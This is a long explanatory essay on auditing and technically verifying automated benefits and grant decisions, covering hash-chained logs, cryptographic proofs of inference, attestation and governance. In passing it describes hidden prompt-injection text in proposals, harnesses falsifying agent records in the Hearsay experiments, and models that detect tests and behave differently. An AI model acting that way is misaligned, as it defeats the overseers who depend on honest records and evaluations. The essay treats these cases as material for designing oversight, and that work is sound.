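If 2 per cent of files contain an improper override, an auditor needs a random sample of 149 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This assumes that she recognises an improper override when she sees it. If a plausible note fools her half the time, her chance of finding one in a sample of 100 drops from about 87 per cent to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. She can also check files that look suspicious, and will probably find more improper overrides that way, but she must keep those files out of the random sample if she wants to estimate how common the problem is.

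Auditors who sample from the log can't select an intervention made by telephone and never logged, however large the sample. If the call leads to an override, the override is at least in the log, with a respectable reason attached. If the call persuades a caseworker to accept a refusal she was about to override, the auditor sees one more agreement among thousands. Auditing the log may even encourage people to telephone so that their interventions aren't recorded.

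That is why she also interviews staff. She speaks to caseworkers separately, before she speaks to their managers, and starts with particular files. "Who talked to you about this claim?" is a better question than whether anyone behaved improperly, because the caseworker may have taken the remark about shoulders for ordinary guidance. Staff may forget what happened or be afraid to describe it, so the auditor should compare what she hears with the figures. If a team's overrides fell from 6 per cent to 1 per cent in the week after a meeting, she can ask everyone who attended what was said.

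Finally, she checks who answered each escalation in the sample, how long the answer took, whether the refusal was put on hold in the meantime, and whether the answer changed anything beyond that one file. Fifty caseworkers might each have reported a missing scan and received a prompt, courteous reply while the data feed went on dropping scans. Because each reply would look good on its own, she would miss that failure unless she grouped the escalations by cause, which DHS failed to do with its tribunal losses.

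She can test the path as well as review its history. With the director's permission, she could plant twenty invented claims that each lack a document and count how many of them staff escalate. Even if staff escalated all twenty, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent, so the test is more useful for finding faults than for showing that the path is reliable.

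### Who appoints the auditor

If the agency's director chooses the auditor, sets her budget and edits her report, staff have little reason to report the director's conduct to her. Formal independence is not enough, as the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt showed. Auditors also need access to information. The Oversight Board asked Meta 74 questions about its cross-check programme, and the company answered 58 in full, 11 in part and five not at all. The Board had already complained, after an earlier case about Donald Trump's accounts, that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about the programme.

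An organisation that chooses its own auditor can also limit her without refusing any of her requests. She might worry that a harsh report would lose her the next contract. The agreed scope can also limit her if it leaves out the most embarrassing process. A bank is less able to limit its examiners in these ways, because the regulator chooses them and the bank can't decline them.

The organisation may also want the power to redact her report, and some redactions are easy to defend. A report on Mr Halloran's agency should not contain his medical history, and a report on an AI company should not help anyone steal its model. But the organisation can use the same power to remove the one detail that shows who intervened. Delaying the report can do similar damage if it appears after the contract has been renewed or the appeal deadline has passed.

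A legislature can impose terms that a public agency would not choose. The national audit office or a committee of the legislature could appoint the auditor for a fixed term and pay her from its own budget. The agency could propose redactions, but the auditor would publish the number of requests and the reason for each. If the director wanted to replace "the finance officer" with "a member of staff", the president of the tribunal would decide.

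## What technical measures can prove

Even an auditor with a secure appointment has to trust that the log she is reading is the one the system originally wrote. Technical measures, controls that software or cryptography carries out, can replace part of that trust with evidence. With the right measures, an outsider can tell if anyone, even the administrator who runs the agency's servers, has altered an old entry or swapped a rule.

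### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a very different one. For a good hash function, nobody has published a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

In a hash chain, every log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising the actions of AI agents, computes each entry's own hash from the previous hash, the entry's sequence number and its content. Suppose Mr Halloran's score had stayed at 58 and the engineer had lowered the threshold after the finance officer's question. The log might look like this, with invented hashes of four characters instead of the usual 64.

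| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana Reyes sets the threshold to 60 | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | The engineer changes the threshold to 55 | a41c | c93e |
| 3 | Mr Halloran scores 58, refusal recommended | c93e | e850 |

After Mr Halloran appeals, the engineer edits entry 2 so that it names Ana Reyes instead. The edited entry's hash is 7d02, but entry 3 still gives the previous hash as c93e, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds a break there. If the engineer controls the whole log, he can repair the break by putting 7d02 into entry 3 and recomputing that entry's own hash, which becomes 1f6b. The three entries are then consistent with each other.

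The only remaining evidence is that the chain used to end in e850. If the agency sent that hash to the tribunal on the evening of the decision, the tribunal can see that the log it receives months later ends in a different one. The hash reveals nothing about Mr Halloran's shoulder, but it is enough to expose a change to any earlier entry, because such a change alters every hash that follows.

The tribunal should also keep the number of entries. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes software for screening genetic designs by AI agents, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If the engineer deleted entry 3, the log would look like a valid shorter one. *BioFirewall* also concedes that an administrator who controls both the log and the program that verifies it can rewrite the history unnoticed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about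 any append-only log that an organisation runs for itself.

If an outside party holds a copy of the latest hash, a hash chain proves that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries it covers since the agency deposited it. This holds against everyone inside the agency, including the administrator, provided that the outside party is independent and deposits are frequent. If the agency deposits a hash at midnight, the engineer can alter that day's entries undetected until then.

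A chain does not have to keep medical details forever. In *aiAuthZ*, the software can erase the encrypted contents of old entries while leaving their hashes and outcomes in place, so the chain still verifies. A reviewer could then confirm what was decided, but could no longer judge whether it was right.

### Proving that a secret rule applied to everyone

Some rules, such as those for detecting fraud, have to stay secret for a while. *Accountable Algorithms* (Joshua Kroll et al., 2017) proposes a way for an agency to prove that it applied one fixed rule to everybody without publishing the rule.

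The agency starts with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It adds a long random number to the text of the rule and publishes a hash of the two together. Nobody can work out the rule from the hash, and the agency can't later produce a different rule that matches it. If a court asks, the agency hands over the rule and the random number, and the court recomputes the hash to check that it matches. Without the random number, anyone could discover a simple secret, such as a whole-number threshold from 0 to 100, by hashing all 101 possibilities and seeing which one matched.

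A commitment on its own shows only that the agency had a rule. To show that it used the rule, the agency needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind auditor holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Each time, a colleague who can see colours tells her whether she swapped them. A colleague who was guessing would be right half the time, so 20 correct answers in a row would happen by luck about once in a million attempts. She becomes convinced that the balls differ, but she still doesn't know which is red. Proofs about software similarly rely on random challenges that a false claim would almost certainly fail.

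For each decision, the agency would publish cryptographic commitments to the rule, the claimant's data and the result, along with a proof that applying the rule to the data gives that result. Mr Halloran could check the proof without seeing anybody else's file. He could also check that his commitment to the rule is identical to every other claimant's, which would rule out the agency having added a special rule for roofers on the day his claim arrived.

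This proof can be used as evidence against the agency, so it is stronger than a promise from the director. But its value depends on the agency having published the commitment before it knew who would apply, on the data being complete, and on Mr Halloran's letter containing the same result as the proof. If the scan of his surgeon's letter never reached the system, the agency can produce a valid proof that the rule refuses an applicant without such a letter, even though he had one.

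Applying a rule consistently does not make it fair. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), the law professor Pauline Kim replied to Kroll and his co-authors that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from wider social processes instead of the code. Kroll's method can prove a little more than consistency. For example, an agency could prove that a result would be the same if the claimant's sex were reversed. But someone still has to choose which properties to prove. In the humanities case, DOGE could have committed to its question about DEI and proved that ChatGPT answered it for every grant, and the cancellations would still have been unlawful.

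### Taking the luck out of rerunning

Kroll and his co-authors also point out that an official can rerun a program that makes random choices until he gets the result he wants. One of their examples is the US diversity visa lottery, which selects people for 50,000 permanent-resident visas a year. Its software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat the draw to check the winners. Some applicants suspected favouritism, and programming errors had produced wrong results in the 2012 lottery.

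The remedy is to derive every random choice from one starting number, called a seed, that no interested party controls. The agency could combine a number that the applicant writes on the form, a secret number that the agency committed to beforehand, and an identifier that is hard to change. If the rule, the data and the seed are all fixed, every run gives the same answer. Running Mr Halloran's file ten times would then give the service manager a 20 per cent chance of a refusal, the same as a single run, instead of an 89 per cent chance of at least one.

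An ordinary language model can give different answers on different machines, even with the same prompt and seed, because tiny rounding differences can change a word and then everything after it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) avoids this problem by converting a model to whole-number arithmetic, in which every rounding step is fixed. The system can then prove that a particular model, prompt and seed produced a particular answer, including every random word choice.

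Such proofs have become much more practical since 2024. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the older system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a single use of a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Sable proved 4,096 tokens of text from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about 6.4 cents. At that price, proofs for 20,000 claims a year would cost about $1,280, although longer files would cost more.

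The whole-number version does not exactly reproduce the original model. In one test, the two models' most likely next tokens matched at 86.3 per cent of positions. Two other models that Solberg converted scored within two percentage points of their originals on two standard benchmarks. The proof covers only the converted model, so an agency would have to make its decisions with that model.

Sable's main proofs also leak some information to whoever checks them. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs, a year's work for Mr Halloran's agency, would reveal the parameters of a secret model. The proofs therefore suit openly published models and checks by trusted auditors. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the parameters and works on a far larger model, but Solberg notes that it does not check the random choices, so it would not expose a manager who reran the file. A related design, *FlashProve-Next*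 (2026), also hides the parameters and fixes them through a commitment published before any proof.

Even Sable leaves one loophole. The customer supplies the number used to derive the seed, which protects the customer from the company running the model. In a benefits office the customer is the agency, so the manager could submit the same file repeatedly with a new number each time. To close the loophole, the number has to come from Mr Halloran's form or some other source outside the agency.

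### Remote attestation in grant evaluation

Hardware can provide another kind of evidence with less overhead. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose contents stay encrypted even to the machine's administrators. When the environment starts, the processor can sign a hash of the software inside with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Outsiders can check this signature for evidence of which software the machine loaded, a process called remote attestation.

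*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a funding agency that wants a language model to score proposals. The agency keeps the model and the detailed scoring guide secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them, but auditors must be able to confirm that the agency used the approved versions.

Before scoring begins, the agency signs a list of hashes of the approved model, scoring guide, prompt template and supporting software. It publishes this list, the reference manifest, in a public log. When a proposal arrives, software hashes the original file, strips out hidden content and hashes the cleaned text. It also flags anything that looks like an instruction to the model, such as a request for the maximum score in white text on a white page. The protected environment then starts, and an outside verifier compares the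 processor's signed report with the manifest. The model scores the cleaned proposal inside the environment, which signs the output together with all the hashes and an independent timestamp. Bicakci calls this package an attested evaluation bundle. It goes into an append-only log and to a human panel, which makes the funding decision and records it separately.

Anyone who has the bundle, the manifest and the manufacturer's certificates can make five checks:

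- The report carries a genuine signature from the hardware.
- The software in the environment matches the manifest.
- Nobody has changed the scores since the model produced them.
- The original file's hash matches the file that the applicant submitted.
- The timestamp comes from a trusted authority and predates the dispute.

An applicant could usefully do the fourth check herself by hashing her copy of the proposal, but she would need the bundle. In Bicakci's design, the agency sends the bundle to an auditor or appeal board, and the applicant receives only a score report. She would have to persuade the auditor to do the check or the agency to give her the bundle. Even then, she could confirm that the agency used the approved scoring guide but could not read the guide.

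The bundle is evidence that the cloud company did not read or alter the evaluation and that agency staff did not substitute another model or edit the scores. This evidence holds only if the manufacturer has protected its keys, the hardware has no exploitable flaws, and nobody has physically attacked the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that current server hardware gave up some resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed, so whoever houses the machine must also be trustworthy. An agency worried about its own staff therefore has reason not to keep the server on its premises.

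Bicakci did not measure performance, but tests of similar hardware suggest that speed would not be a serious obstacle. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that protected mode on Nvidia's H100 processors reduced the amount of text processed per second by 4 to 8 per cent. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, found a loss on the newer B200 of about 1 to 3 per cent with careful configuration, but 30 to 40 per cent with standard settings. How often the screening would miss a hidden instruction and how often auditors would understand a bundle matter more here, but there are no comparable figures for either.

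Several tasks remain for governance. Someone has to establish that the model is accurate and unbiased and that the scoring guide rewards good research. Panel reviewers need the competence and incentive to disagree with the model. Bicakci also sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains its own manifest, since it could approve whatever it wanted to run. Bicakci would prefer an independent custodian, but how to set one up is beyond the paper's scope.

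The design's list of threats covers substituted models, edited scores and altered proposals, but it omits an important one for informal influence, an insider who scores the same proposal ten times and keeps the bundle he likes. That bundle would pass all five checks because every part of it is genuine. The log should contain the other nine runs, but it is outside the protected environment, so a dishonest operator could omit them. A seed that depends on the applicant would close this gap, as would a counter inside the environment that numbers every run and can't go backwards.

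The cleaning step could also hurt an honest applicant. It keeps only readable text and the document's structure, so it might well remove a scanned letter like the one from Mr Halloran's surgeon. The two hashes would prove that the agency received the letter and that the software removed it in the approved way.

### Receipts for decisions

Mr Halloran would be in a stronger position if he held some of the evidence himself. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes software that applies a fixed policy, such as a rule on which requests to block, to each request made to an AI system and issues a signed receipt for each decision. The receipt identifies the request, the record of the decision and that record's place in the sequence. The record is bound to the exact text of the policy. If the operator later denies having such a record, the person with the receipt can demand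 the entry that matches it.

The receipt also shows whether the record had reached permanent storage before the software answered. A program can answer immediately and save the record afterwards, but a crash in between would erase the evidence of a decision that has already taken effect. Waiting for storage is much slower. On a laptop-class processor, the software handled about 27,193 requests a second without waiting and about 242 when it waited, and the typical delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. The slowdown would matter to a company that filters millions of chatbot messages, but a benefits agency that waited for storage every time could issue receipts for all 20,000 of its annual claims in under a minute and a half.

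If someone resubmits the same request under the same number, the software returns the original decision. If the content has changed, it rejects the request. This obstructs a manager who wants to try again, unless he can get a new number. Using the claim number, which Mr Halloran also has, as the request number would help.

A receipt protects its holder if an operator later loses or rewrites the record, but only if the operator's signing key is safe and the software is genuine. An operator with the key could show one history to Mr Halloran's adviser and another to the auditor, and they would notice only if they compared the two. Staff could also bypass the software, which would leave no receipt. Beshane tested one simple policy on one machine, and the receipt does not prove that a language model ran correctly. An earlier version of the project promised cryptographic proofs, but Beshane dropped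 them after the published software failed to reproduce the performance claims.

### Several signatures before an agent acts

A decision can rest on false information even when its record is flawless. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes letting an AI agent plan freely but preventing it from taking certain serious actions until several independent sources have confirmed the facts. To prescribe a controlled drug, for example, an agent would need signed statements from the patient-records system, a drug-interaction service and the register of licensed prescribers.

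The agent first declares the action it proposes, and a central program, the hub, gives that action a unique number. The agent then collects the statements signed by the sources, which it can't forge because it doesn't have the sources' signing keys. Each statement must carry the action's number and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse an old statement or use one issued for another patient. The hub verifies the signatures, applies a fixed policy to the facts, and refuses the action unless the policy allows it.

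In Mr Halloran's agency, the hub could block every refusal letter until the post room had signed a count of the medical documents it received, the retrieval system had signed a count of those it holds, and the two counts matched. In his case the post room received twelve and the retrieval system held eleven, so the hub would have blocked the letter. The head of policy could also sign the threshold, which would have exposed a change from 60 to 55 that she never approved.

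Requiring several signers also makes pressure on individuals less effective, if the signers are independent. Suppose the finance officer has a one in four chance of talking any one signer into a false statement. If he needs false statements from three independent signers, his chance falls to one in 64. But if all three report to the same director, he may only need to persuade the director.

The signatures prove that each source made its statement about this particular action, which makes it harder for an agent, or a person directing it, to skip a check. They don't prove that the statements are true, and a signature is valid even if the signer was careless. Salfeld-Nebgen built a demonstration but reports no measurements. The paper leaves people to decide which actions need this treatment and what evidence to require, and any action they leave out gets no extra protection.

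### Integrity, completeness and validity

A record has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since they were made. It is complete if it contains everything relevant. An entry is valid if it is true. Vendors often blur the distinctions between these properties by calling a log "tamper-proof", and an agency that buys such a log may believe it has all three.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof that a log's integrity does not establish its completeness. If the finance officer contacted the engineer and nobody logged it, the agency's log for that month would contain the same entries, signatures and hashes as if he had never made contact, and so would the tribunal's copy. Any test that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both cases, so it can't establish that there was no contact. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident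 log for AI agents, explicitly lists completeness as something the log is not designed to provide.

Sealing a record does little to help if its writer falsifies it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that run an AI agent and normally also write the record of what it did. They had one harness seal its own record with a hash chain and made it falsify what it wrote. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

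The researchers also kept a separate ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model, and of the programs the agent started. Comparing the ledger with the record exposed all 28 falsehoods. In a harder test, they set the comparison rules before any records existed, and found 64 of 66 alterations without mistaking an honest record for a false one. In a related test, human readers who had only the record recognised just 37 per cent of the altered copies by majority vote.

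The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. In 19 of 28 runs, the record kept by SWE-agent, a widely used harness, omitted actions that the model had requested and the harness had refused. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

A second record, kept by someone else, is therefore the best technical aid for checking whether the first is complete. One may already exist, because companies that provide models often store their own copies of each call. When Dai and colleagues retrieved 708 of these copies from a provider, all matched the ledger exactly. An auditor could use such copies to find the nine runs that the service manager discarded, if the manager made them through the agency's account. But the experiments involved programming tasks of at most seven minutes. The ledger also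 covered only what passed through the two points where the researchers had installed it, so it would not capture a conversation in the corridor.

Validity is even harder to prove. In another experiment, a harness changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the message ledger, so the ledger accurately recorded a false result. Dai and colleagues caught the change because the ledger also held the test program's exit code, which showed that the test had failed. A benefits decision seldom leaves comparable evidence. When an officer writes that she refused a claim for lack of medical evidence, a hash chain can prove that she wrote it that day, but not that it was her reason.

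### Five forms of interference

The table compares the measures, assuming that someone outside the agency holds the latest hash and the commitments.

| Interference | Hash chain | Commitment and proof | Remote attestation | Signed receipt | Several signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a log | Exposes it | Exposes changes to committed data | Exposes edited outputs | Exposes it if the holder kept the receipt | Exposes edited statements |
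| Changing a rule secretly | Only if the system logs the change | Exposes it | Exposes it if the manifest's custodian is independent | Exposes it if an auditor compares policies | Blocks it if the rule's owner must sign |
| Rerunning a prompt and choosing | Only if the system logs every run | Prevents it if outsiders control the seed | Not in the grant design | Only under the same request number | Only if someone independent signs for the number of runs |
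| Never logging a contact | No | No | No | No | No |
| Pressing the signer | No | No | No | No | Makes it harder if the signers are independent |

The measures work best in the top row, which concerns only integrity. They help against secret rule changes and reruns as long as the rule and the runs stay inside the system. They don't cover an analyst's experiments with prompts on a private account or a finance officer's phone call, because both happen outside the system.

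An agency can bring more activity into the recorded system by requiring every question about a threshold to go through a ticketing system before the engineer can change anything. The software can then refuse a change without a ticket, and the hash chain will protect the ticket. This works well for the change itself, which needs access to the software, but less well for the conversation behind it, since the finance officer can talk to Ana Reyes first and let her open a ticket that gives a respectable reason.

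The decision officer's signature has a similar limit. Software can tie it to the exact text of Mr Halloran's letter, so that nobody can swap in another letter after she signs. In an invented case of Zhao's, an AI agent's log shows that a user confirmed an email, but the authorisation server has no approval covering that recipient and attachment, so the confirmation does not count as approval. If the agency requires approvals that specific, it can prove which letter the officer's account approved and when. According to Zhao, though, no record can show what an approver understood. Signing four seconds after the file opened is good evidence that she didn't read it, but signing after twenty minutes doesn't show whether she spent them weighing the surgeon's letter or listening to her supervisor.

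## Do the controls depend on governance choices?

A log can prove that the decision officer signed four seconds after Mr Halloran's file opened. Someone still has to rule on whether that counts as deciding his claim, and on what happens to the refusal if it doesn't. Such rulings are governance choices: decisions about who has authority, who may see or reopen what, and what follows from a breach. The argument that all four controls depend on them runs like this:

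1. Each control has settings. Someone must settle what counts as a decision, who may read the record, who may reopen a case and what a breach costs.
2. These settings allocate authority, and no technical fact fixes them.
3. The people who choose the settings are often the people whose influence the controls should limit.
4. Technical measures therefore cannot supply the controls unless someone able to bind powerful people makes these choices and enforces them.

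The controls depend on governance choices partly by definition, because a governance choice is a decision about authority and the controls' settings are such decisions. It is an open question whether software can make those decisions unnecessary or enforce them without an institution's help.

### What the settings decide

Mr Halloran's agency could choose each setting narrowly or widely.

| Setting | Narrow choice | Wide choice |
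|---|---|---|
| What counts as a decision | The signed refusal | Also the threshold, the prompt and every run of the model |
| Who may read the record | The agency's managers | Also the claimant, the tribunal and an outside auditor |
| Who may reopen a case | The officer who signed it | Also the tribunal and the ombudsman |
| What a breach costs | A word from the team leader | Loss of access to the settings, and a new decision for everyone affected |

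If the agency made all four narrow choices, the finance officer could still get the threshold lowered even if every hash chain and signed receipt worked perfectly. The change would not count as a decision, so nobody would have to give reasons for it, and only his colleagues could read about it.

A simple formula illustrates the last row. Suppose someone gains *G* by interfering and loses *S* if exposed, and the chance of exposure is *d*. On average, interfering is worth *G* − *dS*. Technical measures can raise *d*, but *S* depends mostly on the rules. If a lower threshold earns the finance officer a $3,000 bonus, and the penalty is a reprimand he would pay $500 to avoid, he gains overall even if exposure is certain. If he would pay $10,000 to avoid the penalty, it deters him once the chance of exposure passes 30 per cent. The formula leaves out embarrassment, which can hurt without any formal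 penalty, but only if the record reaches people whose opinion he cares about.

### Defaults that nobody chose

An agency's choice of software can determine some of the settings, which seems to weaken the claim that no technical fact fixes them. Suppose a product deletes logs after 30 days, lets users switch off the audit trail and displays the summary above the documents. An agency that installs it has decided several settings, perhaps without noticing.

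*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) takes this objection further. It describes an "oversight fallacy", in which officials review a system's outputs although its designers have already fixed its objectives, data and trade-offs. In its invented example, a city buys a platform that coordinates traffic, energy, policing and budgets, and later authorises an update that lets the platform set intermediate goals for itself. Investment shifts towards neighbourhoods that already perform well. More police go to areas with more recorded incidents, and they then record more incidents there. Nothing has malfunctioned, but no official can fully explain how the system resolved the trade-offs.

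The example is hypothetical, and the real systems Santoro mentions, such as Allegheny County's child welfare tool and adaptive traffic signals, are much narrower. But his point about timing already applies to Mr Halloran's agency. Long before the decision officer saw a file, the project team had chosen to predict a return to any paid job, and however carefully she worked, she could not restore the statute's test.

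Santoro wants limits built in before deployment, rather than leaving the software to allocate authority. These limits would cover what a system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone and when someone must retrain it or shut it down. He also wants elected officials to authorise the value judgements in them. So the objection modifies the premise but doesn't refute it. A default can cause the agency to keep logs for 30 days, but that doesn't mean 30 days is long enough. If nobody reviews the default, a product manager at the vendor in effect decides how long the agency keeps its logs.

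Testing has the same limit for the threshold. It can show how many errors of each kind a change would cause or prevent, but not how much weight each kind should get. Suppose the agency finds that lowering the threshold from 60 to 55 would add 400 refusals, 250 of them for people who can work and 150 for people who can't. The change looks like an improvement if a wrongful refusal is as bad as a wrongful payment, but it does more harm than good if a wrongful refusal is twice as bad, because the 150 then count as 300.

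Sometimes an AI tool is hard to check mainly because its maker withholds access, rather than because it is technically complex. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) examines COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed its use, with written warnings and on condition that it did not determine the sentence, although the judges could not check its method, which the maker kept secret. Anyone with statistical training could have assessed the tool if given access, so Rost calls the gap in accountability "institutional, not epistemic".

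He thinks the position is different for the most capable models. Some can detect a test and behave differently during it, and access to all their parameters and training logs does not solve this. A regulator with every legal right it asked for could still be unable to find out what it needed to know. Technical facts therefore limit which settings would achieve anything, even if they don't determine which should be chosen.

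### Whether people can bind themselves

Nobody has counted how often people write the rules that should restrain them, so the third premise's claim that this happens often rests on examples. There are many, including AI companies that designed their own voluntary safety commitments, agencies that may approve their own software, and organisations that negotiate the terms on which evaluators examine them. European data protection law is one counterexample, because the companies that must comply with it did not enact it.

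The better objection is that people can restrain themselves by fixing a rule in advance. Doing so protects well against favours to particular people, but poorly against an interest that the rule's author can foresee. Ana Reyes, the head of policy, could publish a threshold in January, before she knows who will apply, and commit the agency to it for a year. But she already knows that the agency will always want to spend less, and she could set the threshold with that in mind.

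Outsiders can make the commitment harder to undo. Suppose the software accepts a new threshold only from someone who enters a secret number. The agency can split that number among several people by drawing a line on a graph whose height at zero is the secret, then giving each person another point on the line. Any two people can draw the line through their points and read off the secret. One person alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can have any height at zero. Using a parabola instead raises the requirement to three people. The agency could give one point each to Reyes, the tribunal's president, the ombudsman, the national audit office and a claimants' association. Reyes would then need two outsiders to change the threshold, and the agency would need a new secret afterwards because three people would know the old one.

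This would stop the finance officer from getting the threshold changed by speaking privately to the engineer. It would not stop the director from buying a second system without the lock or telling officers to treat 55 as a "strong indication", or a minister from replacing the key-holders. The agency would also need a fast way to correct a wrong threshold, and anyone who wanted to exert pressure would soon learn to present their request as an emergency.

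A locked setting can also stay the same while the way people use it changes. Five key-holders guarding the number 60, for example, would not notice that officers had stopped reading anything else. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, describes a model that an organisation approves for summarising documents and later uses to rank or screen them, while the approval and the risk register remain in order. Erpenbach recommends a periodic "functional continuity review" to check what the system now does, who relies on it and whether that is still the role somebody approved.

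People can bind themselves to some extent if someone else holds something they can't easily take back. Choosing that person and deciding who may replace them are also governance choices.

### Cheaper review and the "Fourth Settlement"

The power to demand an explanation depends on cost as well as authority, though the argument's conclusion addresses only authority. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that AI could make checking government cheap enough to change what courts, legislatures and the public can reasonably demand.

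Caputo, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, starts from the problem that governments need experts to deal with complicated issues, but expertise makes their decisions hard for outsiders to follow. In his account, US law addressed this problem three times, first over the railways, then over the New Deal and then over modern science. Each time, judges who could not assess the substance of a decision checked the procedure instead, and the procedures accumulated. A recent revision of the limit on fine particles in the air changed one number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble.

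His proposed fourth settlement has three parts.

The Model and System Dossier would extend the official record of a decision to the AI system behind it. It would record what the system does, what data it uses, how it performed in tests and for whom, how the agency monitors it, and what restrictions the vendor imposes. It would also include a log of changes and the names of the people who can authorise them. The entry on whether human reviewers actually use their discretion would be particularly useful to Mr Halloran.

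A material-model-change trigger would require the agency to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects when an update significantly changes who wins, which factors matter, how groups fare or how the system works. In Caputo's example, a benefits model switches from relying on work history to relying on medical evidence after retraining. Applicants need to know what to send, even if the model approves the same share of claims. The vendor's update that added four points to shoulder injuries would probably qualify too, depending on how large a shift the agency had defined in advance as material. People seeking informal influence might be tempted to pressure the agency over that definition.

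Under the third part, deference to audit, a judge would presume that the technical part of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had kept its dossier, tested and monitored its system, and obtained independent verification. A claimant could still win by showing a specific flaw, but not by asserting that AI is untrustworthy. This would give agencies a good reason to pay for audits. It would also shift authority to the auditors, because they know more about the system than the judge who defers to them, and Mr Halloran's adviser would have to look for the flaw in a document that the agency wrote.

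Much therefore depends on who the auditors are. Caputo suggests a mix of units inside each agency, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office and a central reviewer, perhaps in the White House budget office. Of these, only the Government Accountability Office works for Congress. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the President. If the pressure on an agency came from the White House, as people at the humanities endowment believed it did, most of the auditors would answer to the President, as would the officials they were auditing.

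The point about cost is his strongest, and it can be illustrated with Mr Halloran's agency. A person who took 45 minutes to re-examine each of its 20,000 claims would need 15,000 hours. A second AI system could read them all and flag, say, 1,000 for a person to re-examine, which would take 750 hours. Suppose five approvals were favours, and the system had an even chance of flagging each. It would flag at least one with a probability of

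1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97, or 97 per cent.

The ombudsman's random sample had only a 7 per cent chance of catching at least one of the five favours. The system's 97 per cent chance depends on the favours being independent. If one analyst disguised them all in the same way, the system might catch all five or none, and its chance would be closer to 50 per cent.

Caputo acknowledges that AI can help legislators question an agency but can't make an unwilling Congress do so. He also thinks that choices between competing values, such as how much safety to give up for access to a drug, need democratic approval, and warns that officials could hide such choices behind an apparently neutral system. He writes that the proposal fails if audit costs rise in step with the complexity of what is being audited, because the dossier then becomes another layer of paperwork.

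Easier review therefore weakens the argument's conclusion without overturning it. The Robodebt appeals branch could not read 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. A model could now sort them, which removes an excuse but not the department's willingness to ignore the decisions it disliked.

### Perfect logs without rights, and rights without logs

Imagine two agencies, each with half of what Mr Halloran needs.

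The first records everything in a log that nobody can alter. The log contains every prompt, discarded run and phone call, even the remark about shoulders at the caseworker's desk, which is more than any real technology could capture. But no claimant, court, auditor or journalist has a right to read it, and the director decides who can. The log contains the evidence that would overturn Mr Halloran's refusal, but he can't use it. The director can look up which caseworkers override the model most and speak to them privately, so the log makes informal influence easier.

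*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) gives a milder real example, in which a request for data about rental subsidies was refused.

The second agency keeps no records except the letters it sends. Mr Halloran has full rights to challenge its decision, including a free lawyer and a tribunal that can question anyone and order anything. But the decision officer can't tell the tribunal why she refused his claim, because she signed 6,000 letters last year and doesn't remember his. The tribunal can still read a new letter from his surgeon, decide the claim afresh and pay him. It can also presume against the agency because of the missing records, and order it to start keeping them.

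It can't discover that the finance officer had the threshold lowered, so it can't find the other people whom the change harmed. The brother-in-law's favour also goes undetected. This can happen without anyone at the agency intending it. Cobbe and colleagues call it "unwitting opacity" when nobody thought to record what a reviewer would later need.

Mr Halloran should prefer the second agency, because it pays him. A more general reason to rank rights first is that a tribunal with enough power can order a log, whereas keeping a log doesn't create a tribunal. But a right that a legislature creates in 2030 can open a log from 2026 only if someone kept one at the time. The judge in the humanities case could order the release only of messages that had survived. People who are losing the argument about access therefore still have good reason to press for preservation.

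The first agency could make a small technical change to stop the director from refusing claimants access to their records. It could encrypt each record and print the key on the claimant's decision letter. This would come close to enforcing a right of access through software. But somebody would have to overrule the director to build it, and after reading the finance officer's question, Mr Halloran would still need someone to reopen the case.

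### Three positions and a joint approach

People who put institutions first would say that the thought experiment proves their case. They think the usual problem is that nobody with power has demanded an answer, as with COMPAS, and that better tools will go unused until somebody does. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI governance written mostly by technical researchers, likewise treats rights and responsibility as matters that cannot be settled by changing a single model. This position is weak in its confidence in institutions, because the need for somebody to constrain the powerful does not guarantee that such a person exists or will choose well.

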